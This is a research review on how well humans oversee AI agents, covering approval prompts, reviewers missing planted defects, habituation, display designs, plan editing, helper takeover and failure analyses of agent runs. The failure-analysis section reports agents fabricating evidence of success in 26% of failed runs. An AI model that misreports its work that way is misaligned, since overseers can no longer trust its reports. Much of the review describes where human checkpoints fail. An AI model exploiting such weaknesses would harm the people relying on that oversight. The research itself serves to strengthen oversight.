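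Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of this difference arises because people who find a defect also spend time repairing it and testing the repair, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of review would have caught the missed defects. Participants who resolved the defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so keystroke logs would be a poor way to identify careful reviewers.

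One of the tasks shows why so much checking came to nothing. The agent had to write a function that totals a member's charges, and the seeded error made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, nor would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got in each silent-defect task:

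| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required ones | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk connected with the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Most of the failures occurred because participants chose the wrong thing to check. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than the rules required, but in only 40 did they test a risk specific to the task. In five tasks they misread output that revealed the defect, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A better display would not necessarily have helped them notice the defect in those five tasks or correct it in those four. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes developers treating test results as guarantees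 that an agent's code is correct, a habit that would produce the same failures in real work.

The share of silent defects resolved rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants made extra checks about equally often in both rounds but interpreted the results better in the second. One participant, who had failed a task after feeling sure of all three, concluded that the questions might contain a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. The experiment had no group without feedback, however, so some of the rise may have come from practice with the tasks. Few reviewers at work receive such prompt feedback on what they missed, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide to ordinary practice. An employer could try to reproduce the improvement by planting errors and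 showing reviewers the ones they overlooked.

The order of the tasks may have mattered too. When a silent defect came directly after a blatant one, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9.1%). The researchers interpret this as a brief return of attention that fades after one correct task. The difference is significant at the conventional 5% level (p = 0.046), but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and one more resolved defect would have doubled their rate. Across all task orders, participants resolved about two in five silent defects whether or not they had already met a blatant one in that round. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but it needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

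### Habituation and automation complacency

Psychologists have two explanations for why attentive people stop looking closely. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated event. A person who has approved fifty harmless commands begins to approve new ones without checking them. Automation complacency is a decline in monitoring that happens because a system has worked well so far. It can affect even someone who sees few prompts, if the agent's work has usually been right.

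The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is what habituation would produce. The fall from 50% to 9.1% in *Looks Fine to Me*, if it is real, looks more like complacency, since participants had seen only one correct result in between. Removing unnecessary prompts should reduce habituation, but it would not prevent complacency, which could get worse as agents improve and reviewers see fewer errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* connects this with what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system can do by itself, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors from more reliable future agents than they do from today's.

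Reviewers sometimes have good reason to check less closely. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve more effort. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they adjusted their oversight to the risk, the difficulty of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. Several skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because reading it took too long. These reviewers might check a payment more carefully than a practice exercise, but an experiment without real consequences can't measure the difference.

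In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same decline outside the laboratory. They analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub over about seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

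A general loss of strictness would not explain the trend, because the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. Approval of agents' code also rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, so steady improvement in the agents is a less likely explanation. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality and accept that agents may have improved. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs an agent does well and assigned it more of those. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, which weakens the fall in comments as evidence.

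Waiting times suggest that reviewers were overloaded. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, which Yu and colleagues attribute to longer queues. The GitHub data fit Bartolucci and Vivo's model of an overloaded reviewer about as well as they fit habituation, so they do not distinguish between the two explanations.

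### Which checkpoints the two experiments cover

The result of Anthropic's experiment applies most directly to permission prompts that interrupt many times in one session and show little beyond the command. It applies less to a prompt that appears once a week, before a large payment, with an explanation of what the payment is for, because the reviewer would not be used to seeing identical prompts and would have more to lose from a mistake.

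*Looks Fine to Me* covers the acceptance of finished work under conditions that favour the reviewer. The work was a single function that the agent had written minutes before and the reviewer could run. A person accepting the result of a 300-step run across three business systems would have more to inspect and fewer ways to test it. But they might also know the business better than a student knows an unfamiliar programming exercise, which would help.

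The two experiments provide no evidence about plan approval, scheduled review or escalation by the agent. Each also gave all its participants the same checkpoint, so the experiments can show that people miss many errors under a given design, but not which changes to it would help.

### What the reviewer sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of an approval screen to study actions that look harmless in isolation. For example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent asks for permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to keep private.

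The researchers assigned 20 volunteers to each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about acceptable requests and six about requests that broke the user's instructions. The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in one statement of the consequence, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and linked that statement to the supporting log entries.

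| Approval screen | Violations refused | Acceptable requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool call | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The table includes false alarms, so it can be used to answer the question that Anthropic's figures leave open. By Zhao and colleagues' rule for checkers that make mistakes, the short description cut the odds that an approved action was a violation by 40%, and the fullest screen cut them by 72%. With more information, people became more suspicious of every request but also better at telling the two kinds apart.

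Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Reorganising them reduced approvals of violations by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. Reorganising the facts made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, which is where good review matters most in a long run. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest screens.

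Even with the short description, participants caught 45% of the violations, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, although the violations were subtler. The most likely reason is that half of the requests were bad and participants had nothing to do except judge them, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done and saw only one dangerous prompt. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that habituation becomes the main danger when violations are rare, so their ranking of the four screens is more useful than the catch rates. At the median speeds in the table, 100 approvals take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the fullest screen. A person who has to approve 100 actions a day may soon stop reading the extra text.

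A good display can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 12 participants each. Participants used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lets people edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of them found the right answer.

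The second study compared three summaries of a completed run, each with screenshots as evidence. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this in 39% of cases with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary whose phrases linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The differences are only suggestive, since each format had its own tasks and each participant saw two wrong answers per format. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This helps to explain the differences, because the flowchart emphasised the process, while the list of assumptions drew attention to choices that could make the answer wrong even when every step looked sensible.

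In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with easier access to the agent's steps. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. A company that judged the new display by speed and user satisfaction would therefore have considered it successful.

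### How often and when the agent asks

If reviewers missed errors only because of habituation, asking them less often should raise the catch rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a small preregistered test of this, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were needed for the user's requests, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

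One group of participants approved or refused all 18 actions. In a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, and the second blocked 53.9%. Nearly halving the number of prompts did not make participants stricter, even though most of the remaining prompts were for unrequested actions. The simulated day took only a few minutes, too short for much habituation, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's finding about long sessions. It suggests that people also approve unrequested actions for reasons other than boredom.

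One possible reason is that they did not regard the actions as errors. Of the participants who approved every action individually, 88% let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would find helpful. But a third group approved 24 of 56 requests to do things they had said before the task that the assistant should never do. This group had set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves.

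The group with standing rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved everything individually, after adjustment. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan cannot explain why this group was more lenient than the others, partly because its participants were prompted only about the categories they had marked "ask". Some of the group were also recruited later and not randomly assigned, though the result was similar without them. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

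Plan approval changes the timing more, since the person intervenes before the agent has done anything. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise web-browsing agents under four oversight strategies. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not bring an equally strong improvement in people's ability to stop a problematic action once it was visible on the screen. Plan approval may thus reduce errors mainly by preventing them. An experiment that planted an error during the run and recorded only whether the reviewer caught it would miss this benefit.

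## Experiments on whether human intervention improves the finished work

Noticing an error improves the result only if the person acts on it and the repair works. *Magentic-UI* (2025), the original paper on that web-browsing agent, describes a trial with 12 people. One saw that the agent had collected only five of the six tuna recipes on a website but left the list alone because five was "probably good enough". Another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted it anyway. Several experiments therefore score the completed task with and without a person's involvement.

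### Editing plans and checking actions

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran the largest experiment with ordinary users, reported in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They recruited 248 people online to supervise an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than today's. Each person worked through six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. For each task, the assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each main step into one action. Three of the six plans had flaws.

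The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group accepted the assistant's work unchanged. Another could correct or replace each action, a third could edit the plan before work began, and the fourth could do both. The table gives the share of participants whose task ended correctly.

| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
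| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages are not statistically significant, but there were real gains and losses on individual tasks. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant always missed one of them because it performed only one action per step. Splitting the step would have solved this, yet only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan ended with a correct result. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting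 people correct its actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

The harm was clearest in the alarm task, where success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit a plan that was already correct. The plan's average quality fell from 5.0 to 4.3 on a five-point scale. Edits also lowered the quality of the correct flight and trip plans. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split them 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have removed details that the assistant needed, though the experiment does not establish this.

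In the group that could do both, average success rose by about 15 percentage points on the two tasks that the assistant almost always failed alone, and fell by about 11 points on the two that it almost always got right. The average effect of involvement therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If the agent were more reliable, people would have fewer errors to fix and more correct work to damage, as the compounding model also predicts.

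Most participants could not tell which plans needed editing. On the three tasks with flawed plans, between 73% and 97% of each group trusted the plan. Even with a top-rated plan, the assistant failed in 235 of 717 cases. In almost half of those failures, it chose the right action but filled in a wrong detail, the kind of error that plan approval cannot catch.

The participants were arranging other people's imaginary trips and payments for a bonus of £0.05 per correct result, and people handling their own money might take more care. The sample was large enough to detect only moderate effects, so the experiment could have missed a benefit of a few points. It provides stronger evidence that human edits can do harm than that human involvement has no effect on average.

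### Helpers who do part of the work

Much larger gains appear when the helper can take over. In *CowPilot*, Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that displays each of the agent's proposed actions for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent, do some steps by hand and return control. Three of the researchers acted as helpers on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites.

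An agent running on GPT-4o completed 48% of the tasks alone and 95% with a helper, while people working without an agent completed 89%. With the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, success rose from 4% to 81%, but the helper performed 4.15 of the 8.92 steps in an average task, and the agent took the final step in only 5% of tasks. The 81% therefore mainly reflects what the helpers could do. It is also 8 points below the 89% that people achieved without an agent, which suggests that a poor agent hinders the person helping it, although the difference is only about two tasks.

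The GPT-4o result is more impressive for the effort saved. Helpers stepped in 0.73 times per task and performed 1.14 steps, compared with 9.93 when they worked alone. However, the step count excludes the time they spent watching, and these helpers knew the tool and could already do nearly all the tasks.

*ProSoftArena* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tasks in VS Code, a code editor. At one difficulty level, letting a person take over raised the success rate of an agent running on Qwen2.5-VL from 6.7% to 66.7% and cut the average number of steps from 44.6 to 12.5. If the agent had to decide when to ask for help, the gains were small because it rarely asked. The same was true of an agent running on GPT-5.

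Neither experiment can separate the effect of helpers catching errors from the effect of their doing the work themselves. Separating the two would require another group of helpers who are allowed to tell the agent that a step is wrong but not to perform the correct step.

### Helpers who supply information

The main experiment in *Magentic-UI* simulated the user with an AI model. An agent running on GPT-4o attempted 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, calculations and work with files. The simulated user commented on the agent's plan, answered its requests for help and supplied the final answer if the agent produced none.

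Alone, the agent answered 30.3% of the questions correctly. When it could ask a simulated user for help, it answered 42.6% correctly if that user was o4-mini, a more capable model, and 51.9% if it was another copy of GPT-4o that had a human-written plan for solving each question. The agent asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks with the first simulated user and 10% with the second.

When the helper had a human-written plan, the agent asked for help on about 16 questions but answered about 35 more correctly, so its requests cannot explain the whole improvement. The rest must have come from comments on the agent's plan or from the helper's own final answers, which it gave in 18% of tasks. The human-written plans often contained the answer, and although the researchers instructed the helper not to reveal it, the helper did so in 6% of the tasks where the agent gave the final answer. The researchers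 think the experiment understates the value of human feedback, because a real person can intervene without being asked. But real users rarely have a worked solution, so 51.9% could just as well be too high.

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used human helpers, newer models and much larger tasks. Its 20 programming tasks would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. In one condition, a person gave the agent a plan, without code, before it started. In another, the agent could ask for guidance up to three times, and the helper explained what to do next but refused to write code. The researchers also let agents try again after seeing automatic test results, with no person involved.

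| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, one attempt | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Repeated attempts with test results | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Plan from a person | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Guidance when the agent asks | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 61.7% |

Human guidance at least tripled the success rate compared with a single attempt. It beat automatic test feedback by only 5 percentage points for one agent and about 3 for the other, which could be chance with 20 tasks. However, this comparison favours the automatic feedback, because it came from the same tests that determined the agents' scores. Few organisations have tests that define success so completely, and human guidance would be worth more without them.

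Claude Opus 4.6 also worked faster with a human-written plan, taking 15.4 minutes per task compared with 43.8 minutes with repeated attempts, not counting the time someone needed to write the plan. A difference in knowledge probably explains the contrast with the alarm task. Every task in *LongCLI-Bench* came with a human-written solution, so whoever wrote the plans was likely to know an approach that worked. The users in *Plan-Then-Execute* had only their own judgement of a plan that already looked plausible.

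*LHAW* (2026) isolates the effect of missing information. It removes essential details from the instructions for long tasks, then runs agents with and without a simulated user who answers only questions about those details. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews this and related benchmarks and concludes that missing details lower performance and that clarification recovers part of the loss. The gain from clarification is a good reason to let agents ask questions, but it isn't evidence that a person would catch their mistakes.

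Current agents often fail to ask about requirements the user left out. On information-gathering tasks in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about one the user had already stated. When an agent did ask about a missing requirement on an information-gathering task, the finished work met it in only 10 of 33 cases. The agents met 61% of the same requirements when the request included them from the start.

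Answers to an agent's questions can also mislead it. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of answers contradicted the task, and runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other runs. The contradictory answers may have caused only part of this difference, because agents asked more often on harder tasks.

### When the help arrives

In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), researchers varied how many failures an agent was allowed before it called for help. On a simple task, crafting a wooden sword in a game, the agent always succeeded when the limit was five or lower. On a harder task, crafting a stone pickaxe, success fell sharply when the limit exceeded three. The researchers think the agent had by then reached a state it could not recover from. Higher limits reduced human work, so a company that set its limit only to minimize reviewers' workload would let hard tasks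 fail.

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) tests timing more directly, although the helper is a second AI model. It takes over for a while when the agent loops, performing the same action for a third time in the same situation. This raised success by 25 and 11 points on two benchmarks compared with about the same amount of help at random moments, and the difference was smaller on a third. The experiment tested the trigger and the uninterrupted takeover together, so timing may not explain the whole gain.

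The agent usually failed when it repeated itself. On one of the benchmarks, the agent working alone solved only 3 of the 64 tasks in which it repeated itself and all 36 in which it did not. Ordinary software can count repetitions, so repetition may be a better trigger for a human checkpoint than a request from the agent. It would not help catch errors that occur without repetition, such as a wrong date in an otherwise smooth run.

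### Feedback on work that has failed

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied the review of finished work, using 322 simple, clearly defined jobs that clients had posted and paid for on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Experienced freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 acceptance criteria for each job, graded the agent's work against them and explained what was wrong. The agent then revised the work that failed.

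One round of expert feedback raised the completion rate from 39.8% to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 19.9% to 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 19.6% to 33.5% for GPT-5. Of the failed jobs that got a second attempt, between 18% and 23% passed. The rest failed again even though an expert had identified and explained the faults, so the main difficulty for these models was fixing faults rather than finding them. However, a job had to meet every critical and important criterion to pass, so some of the failures were near misses.

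The design favours human feedback in two ways. Agents revised only work that had already failed, so the completion rate could not fall. A reviewer in ordinary work doesn't know in advance which jobs are wrong and may ask for changes to good ones. Also, no group of agents tried again without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself.

Yi and colleagues also work out when the extra effort pays. If an approach succeeds with probability s, costs c, and a successful job is worth V, its expected net value is sV − c. Adding human feedback is worthwhile if

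V > (extra cost) / (gain in success rate).

GPT-5's gain was 14 percentage points, so a job had to be worth about seven times the average extra cost of feedback and revision for human review to pay for itself. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.5 points, so the job had to be worth nearly nine times the cost. The formula is based on the assumption that a failed job has no value but does no damage. Where failure does do damage, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, human review would pay for itself at lower job values.

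### Effects by form of checkpoint

The experiments with human helpers differ too much in models and tasks to rank the forms of checkpoint, but the size of the effect follows what the helper contributed:

| Form of intervention | Agent's model | Alone | With people | Helper's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the agent's plan | GPT-3.5-turbo | 54% | 47% | Judgement only |
| Checking each action | GPT-3.5-turbo | 54% | 53% | Judgement, some replacement actions |
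| Returning failed work | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 51% | List of faults |
| Supplying a plan | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 58% | A workable route |
| Answering requests for help | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 58% | Explanations and next steps |
| Taking over | GPT-4o | 48% | 95% | 15% of the steps |

Human intervention made a large difference when people knew how to do the task and could pass that knowledge on or use it themselves, but it made little difference or did harm when they could only judge what the agent proposed. A company that adds an approval step therefore probably won't see the gains of *CowPilot* unless its reviewers know the work well and have time to intervene.

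Hardly any of these runs lasted long enough to resemble the jobs for which companies most want checkpoints, and no reported average reached one hour. The tasks in *Plan-Then-Execute* took a few actions, and those in *CowPilot* took seven to nine steps with a helper. Magentic-UI's successful runs on a separate set of web tasks had a median length of under two minutes. The tasks in *LongCLI-Bench* would take an expert more than 16 hours, but agents averaged 9 to 44 minutes in the conditions above. In a longer run, an early correction could save more work, but the helper would also have more to understand before making it.

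### How much review a reliability target requires

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much of an organisation's work people have to check to reach the reliability it needs, and applies the method to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives one of four verdicts and states its confidence as a percentage.

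The organisation accepts verdicts with a confidence of at least τ and sends the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R(τ) = c(τ)·a(τ) + (1 − c(τ))·a_h,

where c(τ) is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a(τ) is the share of those that are correct, and a_h is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. No clinician reviewed any cases for the study. The researchers assumed that a_h was 0.9.

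For a reliability target of 76%, the researchers used half the cases to find the threshold that needed the least review while keeping estimated reliability at 81% or more. The extra five points guarded against choosing a threshold that did well on those cases only by chance. They then applied the same threshold to the other half. A system qualified if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability on that second half was at least 76%.

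GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the first half, at 72.8% and 72.5%. On the second half, GPT-5.4's threshold sent 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5's sent 29.6%. The reported figures imply that 78.2% of GPT-5.4's accepted verdicts were correct, and 83.8% of Sonnet 5's:

- GPT-5.4: 0.608 × 0.782 + 0.392 × 0.9 = 82.8%
- Sonnet 5: 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 85.6%

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better indicated which verdicts were wrong. If the organisation had picked cases for review at random, it would have had to review nearly half of them to reach 81% with either system.

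Both systems ended well above 76%, so the two review rates are higher than the minimum needed to reach it. This is partly because of the safety margin and partly because agents state their confidence in round numbers, which leaves only a few possible thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five values and could meet the requirement only by sending every case to review. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. But Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore advise comparing systems across a range of targets.

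The assumption about reviewers matters more. With a_h at 0.9, no amount of review can raise any of these systems above 90%. GPT-5.4's threshold still qualifies if reviewers reach the correct verdict in at least 80.5% of their cases, and Sonnet 5's if they do so in at least 67.7%. If GPT-5.4 was as accurate on the second half as on the first, about 65% of the verdicts it sent to review were already right. If clinicians left all of those alone and corrected 39% of the wrong ones, the rate at which programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved silent defects, about 78% of the reviewed cases would end with a correct verdict, and GPT-5.4's threshold would no longer qualify.

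## Failure analyses: where errors enter and whether a reviewer could reach them

Failure analyses examine errors that agents made on their own to learn when errors arise in ordinary work and whether a reviewer could have seen them. Experiments with planted errors cannot show either. Researchers read the full log of each failed run and trace the bad result back to the step where the trouble began. They record how the error spread and when the first sign of it appeared, and some also judge which control might have stopped it.

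Three studies from the second half of 2026 supply most of the evidence. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,794 runs by coding agents, of which 1,184 failed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,518 runs in software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) had only 95 failed runs but went furthest in examining what could have prevented the failures.

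### Finding the first error in a log

In one of the coding runs, the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 the agent had settled on the wrong folder, where it then wrote every page. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program Git could not save the work because the folder was not a repository.

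Zhao and colleagues mark three points in each failed run:

- t_err is the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure (step 2 in the example).
- t_lock is the point after which the agent never got back on track (step 6).
- t_obs is the first visible sign of the error (step 23).

The difference t_lock − t_err is the fix window, here four steps. The error then stayed hidden for another 17 steps.

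An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted these labels, and two people checked each failed run and decided the final labels. Their agreement on the three points was at least 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But both worked from the same draft, which may have made their answers more alike.

People agree much less when no model proposes an answer. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students looked for the root cause in failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. They saw a model's summary of events but no suggested cause. When two students read the same log, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Experts settled the disagreements afterwards, but the "first error" in a long log is still partly a matter of opinion.

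The studies also look for slightly different things. Rahman and colleagues mark the first mistake, a decision that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and that led away from a solution. Two people located it independently, with an agreement of 0.73, and a third resolved disputes. An agent can make such a mistake and still succeed. Wang and colleagues instead mark the origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. With these differences in mind, the median positions are:

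| Study | Tasks | Failed runs | Position of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Research questions | 88 | 18% of the way through the run |
| Zhao and colleagues | Command-line tasks | 1,184 | Step 7 (runs had 27 steps) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Command-line tasks | 541 | Step 7 (24 steps) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Software repair | 306 | Step 14 (23 steps) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mixed, mostly trip planning | 1,140 | 48 steps before the end (145 steps) |

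Errors entered early in research questions and command-line tasks, but typically past the halfway point in software repair and probably also in the trip-planning collection. Software repair usually begins with a lot of reading, which may delay the first consequential decision. The two command-line results match almost exactly but are not independent, because both studies took many runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer.

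### The gap between an error and its first symptom

In the coding study's failed runs, the median position was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for lock-in, and about step 16 for the first visible sign. The median fix window, the time between the error and lock-in, was only one step. This is shorter than the five steps between the two medians because the difference between medians need not equal the median difference. There was no window in 39% of failed runs, while in 44% it lasted three steps or more, and in 239 runs (20%) it lasted more than ten. A review every ten steps would be certain to fall inside the window only in that last group.

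However, lock-in depends on what the agent did when left alone. Zhao and colleagues stress that lock-in means they never observed a recovery afterwards, not that recovery was impossible. A person who spotted the wrong folder at step 10 could have told the agent to move the pages. As long as the agent has done nothing irreversible, a human reviewer probably has longer than the fix window to correct the error.

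The cause of an error affects what a reviewer would need to see to catch it. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it, or acted without checking. In 32.8% it lacked the knowledge or ability, and in most of the rest something in the environment blocked it. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise. For example, one agent was setting up a shared folder when it got a message that sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and built it somewhere else. Each later command made sense given that belief, so a reviewer looking at one command at a time would have had little reason to object.

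To test whether anyone could catch such failures in real time, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the opening part of 600 runs, half of which later failed, and judge whether each had already passed lock-in. It recognised 18.2% of the runs that had passed lock-in when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. Its warnings were right 82% of the time, but it flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in. The requirements helped most where the agent had ignored one, raising recognition from 3% to 22%. The test included no human reviewers, but the result fits Hossain and colleagues' experiment, in which reviewers refused more violations when the approval screen showed the user's instructions and the full log.

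Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in, the point beyond which the agent could not recover. In another 24%, the agent mostly tried to fix the wrong problem, typically for 21 more steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success at some point, usually starting at or after lock-in.

Errors were also common in successful runs. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but in 92% of the successes and 37% of the failures, agents responded to at least one signal before lock-in. A reviewer who stopped an agent at every mistake would therefore interrupt many runs that would have succeeded anyway.

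The agents in this study used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks. More capable models may well make a different mix of errors, with fewer due to missing knowledge.

### How errors spread

Rahman and colleagues labelled every step of the software and computer-use runs as correct or incorrect. "Computer use" here means work in a command-line terminal. A software agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, 13.7 times as often. For computer-use agents, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%, a ratio of 10.9.

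These ratios do not show that one error causes the next, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose agents make independent errors on 1% of steps in nine out of ten equally long runs, and on 50% of steps in the tenth. A step will then be wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one, a ratio of about 12.

Even so, errors do spread to some extent. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting wrong outputs into an agent's history lowered its later accuracy. They also cite a comparison of repeated runs by the same model on the same task, in which one unusual tool call raised the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points. It is reasonable to expect an uncorrected error to lead to more, but the figure of 11 to 14 times probably overstates how much an early correction would prevent.

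Of the 1,122 runs with a first mistake, 69.5% never reached a solution. Software agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases yet solved 72% of the tasks, while computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but solved only 19%. Language models judged whether the agent had noticed. The researchers attribute the difference between the two kinds of agent to the environment, since software projects come with tests that reveal an error and confirm a repair, but they call the contrast directional.

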